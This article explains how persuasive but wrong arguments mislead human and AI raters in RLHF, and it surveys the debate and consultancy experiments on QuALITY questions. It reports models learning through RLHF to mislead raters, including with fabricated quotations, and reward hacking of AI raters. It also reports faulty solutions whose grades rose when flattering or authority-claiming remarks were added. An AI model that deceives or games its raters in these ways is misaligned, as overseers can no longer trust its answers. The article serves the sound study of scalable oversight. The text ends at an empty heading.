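# Persuasive but wrong arguments as a source of rater error

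## What does it mean for a persuasive argument to mislead a rater, and why reproduce it in an experiment?

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings of their answers. A rater, either a person or another AI model, judges an answer, and training then makes the kinds of answers that raters approve more likely. A persuasive argument misleads a rater when it leads the rater to approve a wrong answer. Researchers study this error by setting up experiments in which they know the right answer, the rater does not, and a person or a model argues for the wrong one.

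In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a text was right. Each rater had the text, typically about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) long, and a language model's choice of answer with an argument for it. Such a text takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, according to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), so raters had time to look something up but not to read it all. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It supported this with what looked like quotations from the text, full of figures about gains to the British and Australian economies. Wen and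 colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. A rater agreed with the model and gave the statistics as a reason.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for a verdict like this. Most of the raters described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and on average they used the full three minutes.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

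Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to train language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised in September 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' preferences, often by showing two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, on them to predict what raters will prefer. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer produced during training.

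The standard reward model gives each answer a number *r*. Training adjusts these numbers so that the predicted probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Truth does not appear in the formula. If raters usually pick a well-argued wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the numbers that best predict their choices put the wrong answer on top. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Wen and colleagues make the point more exact by separating three quantities:

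- True correctness is whether the answer is right. In practice the best available measure is the judgement of several experts without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- Human approval is the verdict of an actual rater, who often works alone and against the clock.
- The reward model's score is an automatic estimate of human approval, and the only one of the three that the policy's training directly pushes up.

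A model's score can rise without human approval rising too. Wen and colleagues recall a summarising model whose developers rewarded it for a high ROUGE score, an automatic count of the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Its summaries were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them. The problem is worse when score and approval both rise but correctness stays the same. The model then seems to be improving, and developers who check a few answers by hand may still be misled, since they are human raters too. Wen and colleagues call this result unintended sophistry if it comes from ordinary training, and intended sophistry if experimenters induced it on purpose.

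RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known result of a calculation. Persuasion remains a problem wherever no such check exists.

### Random and systematic error

Raters make many mistakes that have nothing to do with persuasion, and asking more raters removes many of them. Suppose 11 raters each have a 40% chance of judging an answer wrongly, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least six raters are wrong. The probability of this is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(11−*k*) for *k* from 6 to 11, or about 25%. With 101 raters, it is about 2%. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which shows that a majority vote becomes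 more reliable as voters are added if each voter is independently right more often than not.

Now suppose that the raters read an argument that has a 60% chance of misleading each of them. By the same calculation, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, and with 101 raters about 98% of the time. The raters haven't influenced each other, but they have all read the same argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such shared evidence as a common cause of votes. It makes errors correlated even when people vote in secret, and if it is misleading, it can push every voter's chance of being right below 50%.

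Real sets of questions mix both situations. Suppose each rater errs 20% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half, where a misleading argument is present. Each rater still errs 40% of the time on average, as in the first example, but the panel behaves quite differently.

| Raters | Independent errors, 40% each | Misleading argument, 60% each | Half the questions at 20%, half at 60% |
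|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 49% |

In the mixed case, a very large panel is right on almost all of one half and wrong on almost all of the other, so it does worse than a single rater. A developer cannot tell from an average error rate which column applies. Similarly, when developers fit a reward model to thousands of verdicts, random errors largely cancel out, but errors that lean one way become part of what the model predicts.

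There is good evidence that human errors are systematic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a rhetorical device: an early framing that anchors later judgement, logical fallacies, jargon or length. The other side's speeches were unchanged. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), pooled over debates in which that side was right and debates in which it was wrong. This probably overstates the effect of rhetoric in general, because the study kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone. People were right 63%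 of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the stories themselves may account for some of that gap, because there were only four and the speaking order was fixed within each.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and the reward, made more errors judging the model's answers after RLHF than before it, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the pattern.

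Using a panel of AI raters does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err on the same items. They calculate that *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel. Nobody was trying to persuade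 the judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, so its results reveal shared blind spots but not how easily an arguer could find and exploit them.

### Why the experimenter needs to know the answer

In ordinary training, wrong answers that raters approve look the same as right ones they approve. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs gold labels, meaning answers known to be correct, and has to hide them from the raters, since a rater who could see the correct answer wouldn't be misled by the argument. Gold labels let researchers count how often raters approve wrong answers. Researchers can also use them to test remedies. They keep the questions and the raters' handicap the same, change how they supervise or train the model, and see whether the new verdicts or answers agree with the gold labels more often than the flawed ratings did.

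Debate is the remedy with the longest history here. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. In *AI safety via debate*, they proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge, with each agent rewarded for winning. In one of their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore catch a false total that they could not have calculated themselves, using only a little arithmetic and one check.

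The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Their first test already used a known answer and a judge with limited information. Two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image contained by revealing single pixels to an image classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that eloquence sways people, while it has no effect on a classifier or a primality test.

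In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts only check the result at the end. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. Everyone may one day be in the non-experts' position with a more capable system, but in this experiment the experts can find out whether the non-experts succeeded.

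Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and gold labels replaced the experts. People who used the model's help scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. To maintain the gap in knowledge, Bowman and colleagues left one of the five participants out of the results for each of the two tasks, because that person did so well without help (84% against 57% for the others in one task, 89% against 49% in the other). The model made frequent mistakes, but nobody had told it to defend them.

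In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) added experts who deliberately argue for an assigned answer, and later work has largely kept the paper's terms. In consultancy, one expert argues for a randomly assigned answer, and a less informed rater questions the expert and then decides. The expert defends the wrong answer half the time, and is then called a dishonest consultant. In debate, two experts defend opposing answers before the same kind of rater. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person has to judge the claims of a single source that knows more, but a dishonest consultant is misleading by design, whereas a model after RLHF might be right far more than half the time.

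Both set-ups rely on information asymmetry. The experts can read the source text, but the rater sees only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marks as genuine. In the debates, each expert could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The consultant had twice the allowance, to keep the amount of text per round equal. A time limit, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, is a milder handicap because the rater can still look up a suspicious quotation.

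### The QuALITY dataset

Bowman, Michael, Wen and their colleagues all took questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice reading questions originally built to test whether language models can understand long texts. It has 6,737 questions on 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction. In a typical example from *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reuses some of the questions, the reader must say why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man called Tate. The correct option is that Syme expected to collect a reward along the way. The others are that he needed a way back to Earth, respected Tate, or had no plan in life. Someone who has not read the story could find an argument for any of the four plausible.

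Pang and colleagues paid their question writers extra for questions that were hard but had a clear answer, and tested every question on two groups of readers. In one group, five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In the other, three to five people read the whole text without a time limit. The gold label is the majority choice among the untimed readers and the question's writer, and they dropped questions that most untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong went into the HARD subset, which makes up half of the collection. A rater with little time is therefore likely to need help with these questions.

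The untimed readers also named the most tempting wrong option for each question. This was meant as feedback for the writers, but it also gives persuasion experiments a wrong answer for a dishonest advocate to defend. Michael and colleagues, and later Wen and colleagues, kept only the correct answer and this wrong one for each question. Fiction is also useful because general knowledge gives raters little help with the questions. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the rater initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. AI raters may not start out so uncertain, because the stories are freely available online and are probably in the training data of many language models. This does no harm when the model is the expert, but it could remove the information asymmetry when the model is the rater.

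The gold labels are not perfect either. *L-Eval* corrected or deleted questions with annotation errors. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers, three per question and with no time limit, the majority choice matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on HARD questions. Some answers that an experiment counts as rater errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about a story. Michael and colleagues reduced this risk by using only HARD questions that every untimed reader had originally answered correctly.

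## How is the persuasiveness of a wrong argument measured?

The simplest measure of persuasiveness is the win rate, how often a rater picks the answer an arguer defends. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to compare language models that debated questions about QuALITY stories in front of raters who could not read the stories. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters debate the questions twice, swapping answers the second time, and averaged the two results. For example, a debater that wins 80% of its debates when it has the correct answers and 40% when it has the wrong ones has a win rate of 60%, which makes it more persuasive than its opponent.

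Calculating a win rate requires only a record of who won, not gold labels, so researchers can use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. But a high win rate may come from defending either the truth or falsehoods well.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. To compare many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues converted win rates into Elo ratings, a system originally used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). A 200-point lead therefore means winning about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers fixed one debater, an unmodified Claude 2.1, at zero. They then used a computer to find the ratings that best predicted the actual win rates. Playing all 20 debaters against each other would have taken 190 pairings, so they instead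 ran four rounds that matched debaters with similar records, which took 40. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N arguments and a second model picks the one it rates most convincing. With 16 drafts per argument, GPT-4-Turbo reached a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 a rating of −60, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them.

The Elo formula is the reward model's formula on a different scale, with one unit of *r* worth about 174 points, so it doesn't account for truth either. To account for it, Khan and colleagues used the gold labels to split each debater into two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the wrong one, and rated them separately. If a model's correct rating is 200 points above its incorrect rating, a rater watching two copies of it debate should choose the right answer about 76% of the time. In their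 experiment, the correct player's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that every debater had an advantage when defending the correct answer, but this advantage increased less consistently with overall persuasiveness.

### False positives and approval

Ordinary training usually has no opponent, only a model's answer and a rater who accepts or rejects it. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters mark as correct, fits this situation better, but it is easy to misread because it can rise without any argument becoming more convincing. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. A model that gets 40 easy and 40 hard questions wrong has a false positive rate of 40%. If training then corrects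 30 of the easy errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 52%.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the example, the rate on those 50 questions is 52% both times. Restricting the count this way shrinks the sample and leaves out any errors that training introduced on questions the model used to get right.

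The false positive rate doesn't measure how often raters reject correct answers, so a rater who rejects everything has a rate of zero. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore also reports how often AI raters reject correct answers. In three pairings of models, moving from consultancy to debate lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the raters rejected about as many correct answers as before. The raters had therefore become better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, rather than just rejecting more answers of both kinds.

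Wen and colleagues also compared the growth in approval with the growth in correctness. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *c* the rate at which raters accept correct answers, and *i* the rate at which they accept incorrect ones (the false positive rate). Approval is then *ac* + (1 − *a*)*i*. Approval can rise without a rise in *a* even if wrong answers have become no more persuasive. With *a* at 50% and *i* at 40%, for example, approval climbs from 55% to 65% if *c* goes from 70% to 90% because the model has learned to explain its correct answers better. Raters then make fewer mistakes. A widening gap between approval and correctness is therefore a warning sign, and the false positive rate is needed to tell whether raters' acceptance of wrong answers contributed to it.

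### Why a more persuasive consultant can make raters less accurate

In consultancy, the experimenter fixes *a* at one half by assigning the correct answer to half of the consultants. The win rate is then (*c* + *i*)/2. The rater is right when they accept a correct consultant or reject an incorrect one, so accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *i*)/2, which depends on the difference between *c* and *i* rather than their sum.

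Suppose that half the consultants argue for the correct answer, and that raters accept 90% of correct consultants and 40% of incorrect ones. The win rate is 65% and accuracy is 75%. If the consultants become more persuasive and the acceptance rates rise to 95% and 60%, the win rate goes up to 77.5% but accuracy drops to 67.5%. Accuracy falls whenever the acceptance rate for incorrect consultants rises by more than the rate for correct ones, which is likely when raters already accept most correct answers. If consultants always win, the rater is right half the time. Khan and colleagues added this data point when they fitted lines to accuracy against win rate, so the far end of those lines comes from arithmetic rather than observation.

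The arithmetic is different when two copies of a model debate. The rater accepts the wrong answer exactly when they reject the right one, so *i* = 1 − *c*. The win rate is always 50%, and accuracy equals *c*, which can rise or fall as both copies become more persuasive.

The fall in accuracy also depends on consultants being wrong half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it picks as correct. On questions about a text that only the consultant could read, it picked the right answer 88% of the time. The table applies the acceptance rates from the example to both situations.

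| Consultant is right | Raters accept correct / incorrect answers | Win rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers approved per 100 questions | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% / 40% | 65% | 75% | 20 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 95% / 60% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 30 | 0.42 |
| 88% | 90% / 40% | 84% | 86.4% | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| 88% | 95% / 60% | 90.8% | 88.4% | 7.2 | 0.39 |

When a consultant is usually right, greater persuasiveness makes raters more accurate because they reject fewer correct answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show that they also approve 50% more wrong answers, each of which would earn a reward in training.

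The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to follow an AI rater while a policy trained on its verdicts. Write TP for correct answers that the rater accepts, TN for wrong answers that it rejects, FP for wrong answers that it accepts and FN for correct answers that it rejects. Then

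MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about the truth. A rater who approved everything would be 88% accurate in the lower half of the table but would have an MCC of 0 by convention. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign that the policy was exploiting its rater's errors. This calls for some caution, because MCC can fall even when the rater's behavior doesn't change. The raters in the first and third rows of the table behave identically, but MCC is lower in the third row because more of the answers are correct. A falling MCC is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation when the policy's accuracy is not improving, as was the case later in their training run without a debate opponent.

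### Changes of mind and degrees of confidence

A verdict is also a crude record of what a rater thinks. An argument that takes someone from 95% to 55% sure of the right answer leaves the verdict unchanged. Researchers can detect such shifts by asking raters how sure they are before and after the argument.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how arguments changed the judgments of people and AI raters. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One was supersonic aircraft, which a participant might believe had never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The researchers aimed for about half of the raters to start with a correct general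 belief about the subject. If every rater started out wrong, even random answers would look like learning, because the raters could only move towards the truth.

People who saw a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Those who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. A small net change can mean that few people changed their minds or that similar numbers did so in each direction, so Carro and colleagues also counted the reversals each way. In another version, the final question was about a different claim on the same subject, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carried over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the evidence for that is weak.

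Confidence ratings are most useful when raters have a reason to give them honestly. Michael and colleagues scored each rater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the rater finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round of argument. Before that deduction, a rater who gave the correct answer 50% scored −1, one who gave it 90% scored −0.15, and one who gave the wrong answer 90% scored −3.3. If a rater believes an answer has probability *q* of being correct but states *p*, the expected score is *q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* = *q*, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score. Debaters received the logarithm of the probability on their own answer. Raising it from 10% to 20% added as much to their score as raising it from 40% to 80%, so even a losing argument could earn some credit.

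Wen and colleagues used a different payment scheme in a second task, where raters judged computer programs. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and an undecided rater got $2. Someone with a 60% chance of being right could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty but only $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. Even with a score that rewarded honest probabilities, many of Khan and colleagues' trainees concluded that the best strategy was always to express maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and had the trainees practise with a calibration game instead.

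Raters are calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. But a rater can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which answer is right, for example by always saying 50% when two answers are equally likely. Khan and colleagues therefore used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). That rater would score 0.25, while one who is always certain and right would score 0.

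### What else can change a verdict

All of these measures can pick up effects that have little to do with the quality of an argument, such as the effect of its length. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings from GPT-4-Turbo. They had also tested having a model criticise and rewrite its argument. This raised win rates but also made the arguments longer, so they could not tell whether the revision or the added length was responsible. From then on, they asked debaters for 100 words and generally discarded drafts outside 70 to 150 words. Padding that wins approval does mislead raters, but researchers who want to compare arguments have to exclude it.

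AI raters may also prefer an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues showed them each debate twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining over 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that this double check made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they recommend randomising the order instead, which requires half as many judgements.

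Models told to argue for a wrong answer sometimes concede, which makes raters look more accurate than they are. In the example with acceptance rates of 95% and 60%, suppose a fifth of the incorrect consultants admit their answer is wrong, and raters reject all of those. The acceptance rate for incorrect consultants falls to 48%, and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 73.5%, although the remaining arguments are just as misleading. When Khan and colleagues gave special tips on deception to the side arguing for the wrong answer, accuracy rose, mostly because the models then admitted which side they were on. The researchers went back to identical instructions for both sides and chose prompts by win rate or Elo rating, since a model that concedes loses on these measures.

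In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, raters did worse against consultants that had chosen a wrong answer than against consultants that had been assigned one to defend. This is probably because a capable model chooses wrong answers mainly on hard questions, whereas random assignment also produces them on easy ones. False positive rates for chosen and assigned answers are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same model and raters.

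Raters can also try to guess who has the wrong answer without weighing the argument. If every rater met equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, someone who had agreed with the first few would have a reason to reject the next. Khan and colleagues prevented this by choosing at random each time whether the consultant would be honest or dishonest. Raters then saw unequal numbers of each, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they showed raters neither speech until both were ready.

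### Persuasive to whom?

A persuasiveness score depends on the rater as well as the arguer. Khan and colleagues had three AI raters judge the same debates between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, with each debater choosing from several drafts. GPT-3.5 won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was the rater, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5. Taken alone, these results would put GPT-4-Turbo ahead by about 260, 190 and 140 Elo points, respectively. The Elo ratings of a version of Claude 2.1 and a version of GPT-3.5 differed by 139 points with AI raters, but the two debaters produced very similar results with human raters.

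Newer models also differ in how reading debates affects their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of rhetoric by keeping each argument the same and adding a persuasive remark that made it no more correct. GPT-4o wrote faulty solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked them. Fourteen AI raters then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a remark. There were seven types of remark. "Authority" mentioned an expert who had validated the solution, "majority" mentioned wide agreement, and "consistency" suggested that the rater had approved similar reasoning before. The others flattered the rater,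 appealed to its role as a logical model, asked for effort to be rewarded, or sought pity.

Hwang and colleagues describe all 14 raters as vulnerable, but the effect varied widely. A claim of expert approval raised GPT-3.5's average score on one benchmark from 4.20 to 4.45, but raised that of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, only from 3.48 to 3.50. An appeal to pity lowered Qwen's score to 3.37. Across four raters and six benchmarks, the appeal to effort raised the average score in 23 of 24 cases and the appeal to consistency in 22, which is hard to attribute to chance. The appeal to the majority raised it in 11 cases and the appeal to pity in 7. A remark with no effect would raise scores about half the time, so there is little sign that these two worked. The paper's average gains for each type, up to 3.55% for consistency, exclude every case in which the score fell, so they overstate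 the typical effect.

These are also changes in score, not in verdict. GPT-3.5 was already giving wrong solutions about 4 points out of 5. Whether another quarter of a point leads to a wrong approval depends on the developer's pass mark.

### Attempts and effects

All the measures so far record an argument's effect on a rater. A cheaper method is to ask a model how manipulative a text looks, but this measures the attempt to persuade and not its effect. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) treat the risk as depending on two separate probabilities, that an AI system attempts to persuade someone and that the attempt succeeds. A heavy-handed attempt may even backfire by making the person more suspicious.

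A preliminary test used a question about disappointing results for an AI safety technique. The supporting documents showed that the experiment was at fault, but contained some superficial evidence against the technique itself. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for the right explanation, and others argued for the wrong one at three levels of aggressiveness. Another copy, which was not told which text was honest, scored each text for manipulation from 0 to 100. When it was given the right explanation, it gave the honest text an average of 5 and the misleading ones between 48 and 64. When it had neither the answer nor the documents, it gave the honest text 41 and the misleading ones between 24 and 31.

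The model rated the honest arguer as the most manipulative when it did not have the source material. The test involved only 20 responses per arguer to a single question, but the model, like a rater in a consultancy experiment, could not read the text. Levy and colleagues stress that they did not measure whether anyone was persuaded, and that the model's scores are not a substitute for human reactions. To measure the effect on people, they propose giving them either an honest or a misleading adviser built from the same model and comparing the people's decisions.

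## How often do raters believe an expert who was told to defend the wrong answer?

When human experts defended the wrong answer in a 2023 experiment, people who could not read the source text believed them 40% of the time. They believed GPT-4 only 13% of the time when it did the same. A few months later, a stronger model misled people at least a third of the time. These rates depend on which questions the researchers choose and what they allow the experts to do.

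### How researchers build the experiment

The researchers first need difficult questions that have one clear answer. Khan and colleagues took questions from QuALITY's HARD subset that every untimed reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous, and where the question's writer agreed with the gold label. Michael and colleagues also left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, since an honest expert would only have to quote those sentences.

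Khan and colleagues paired each correct answer with its most tempting wrong option. They checked each pair by hand and removed questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense when there are only two answers. A tempting wrong answer also makes AI experts less likely to concede, because a long story usually contains some lines that seem to support it. On general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, the models often failed to build a case for a wrong answer and conceded.

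Each consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions, so even the honest consultants read that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". If only the dishonest consultants had read this, a difference in tone might have given them away.

The rater sees the question and both answers but not the story. Each person judges only one question per story, because a session about one question may reveal something that helps with another. This rule left Khan and colleagues with 200 questions for human raters, and they reserved 47 for the main test.

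Experts can quote from the story. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program compared each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked exact matches as verified. The words of a verified quotation are in the story, but the expert may still have interpreted them unfairly, or the next sentence may contradict them.

The researchers also limit the length of a session, because otherwise the experts could copy out most of the story and the rater would no longer depend on them. Khan and colleagues allowed three rounds and 900 words in total, and gave a consultant twice as many words per round as each debater. After the session, the rater gives each answer a probability, and the more probable answer counts as the verdict.

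### Human experts and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 people from New York University, who took turns as experts and raters. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. Some sessions used GPT-4 as the expert, but the raters were always people.

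| Experts | Set-up | Sessions | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Raters were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the experts were human (p = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference when the expert was GPT-4. The researchers estimated that raters could realistically reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because the experts themselves disputed some of the gold labels.

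Earlier debates about QuALITY questions had been less successful. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates and found that neither helped people answer correctly. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the rater could question both sides and decide when to stop, which happened after 2.7 rounds on average. The longer exchanges may have helped, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

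The consultancy averages hide a large difference between honest and dishonest experts. When people defended the wrong answer, raters believed them 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% and about half of the consultants were honest, so raters must have been right in roughly 88% of sessions with an honest human consultant. With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed, and raters were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one.

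Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. A rater who catches a consultant in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, has a strong sign that the consultant's answer is wrong. An honest consultant never provides such a sign, so the rater is left with some doubt. GPT-4 also provided less evidence than human consultants did. It quoted an average of 169 new characters per round out of an allowance of 500, compared with 402 for humans, and about a quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

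These figures come from small samples. If half of the human consultants were dishonest, the 40% is based on about 48 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. The gap between honest and dishonest GPT-4 consultants, with about 38 sessions each, could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between dishonest people and dishonest GPT-4. However, the researchers added consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, several months after the first debates, so the raters' experience and the mix of participants also changed. They acknowledge that they may not have found the best instructions for getting GPT-4 to argue well.

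Raters were often confident when they were wrong. In human consultancy they picked the right answer 74% of the time, but their average score under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the average by at most about 0.2. A rater who was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% confidence would have scored −0.83 before the penalty, so the raters lost about another 0.2 by being too sure or too unsure. This matters in training if a developer gives confident verdicts more weight.

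### A stronger model as the consultant

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert, using the best of 16 drafts for each argument. They recruited 30 people and trained them on easier questions, telling them the correct answers afterwards. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and wrote the best explanations. They avoided selecting raters by accuracy on hard questions because a developer who needed such raters in practice would not have the correct answers to check them against.

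The raters made 953 judgements in the main test. In half of the set-ups, they asked the experts their own questions, and in the others they read a finished transcript in which another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant. The table also shows the accuracy of AI raters.

| Help available | People | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

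The 60% figure for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gains over it are approximate. People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) or asked their own questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to steer the experts towards whatever they were unsure about.

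In Khan and colleagues' study, people reached the right verdict in about 56% to 67% of consultancies with an incorrect consultant, and in at least 89% of those with a correct one. These ranges are estimated from the error counts, because the paper shows the two accuracies only as a chart. People gave the wrong verdict in 22% of all consultancies. In 74% of those cases, or about 16% of all consultancies, they had failed to get key evidence from an incorrect consultant. Incorrect consultants appeared in about half of the sessions, so they misled people at least 33% of the time, or 44% if they were responsible for every wrong verdict.

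This range includes the 40% that Michael and colleagues found for human consultants, so by the end of 2023 a model using best-of-N sampling was probably about as good as a university debater at defending a wrong answer about a story. The comparison is rough because the raters, questions and limits differed.

People were about as accurate with a consultant who defended the wrong answer as they were without help. AI raters may do worse. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small study with 40 questions, found that GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate as a rater with such a consultant than with no help.

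### Why the raters were wrong

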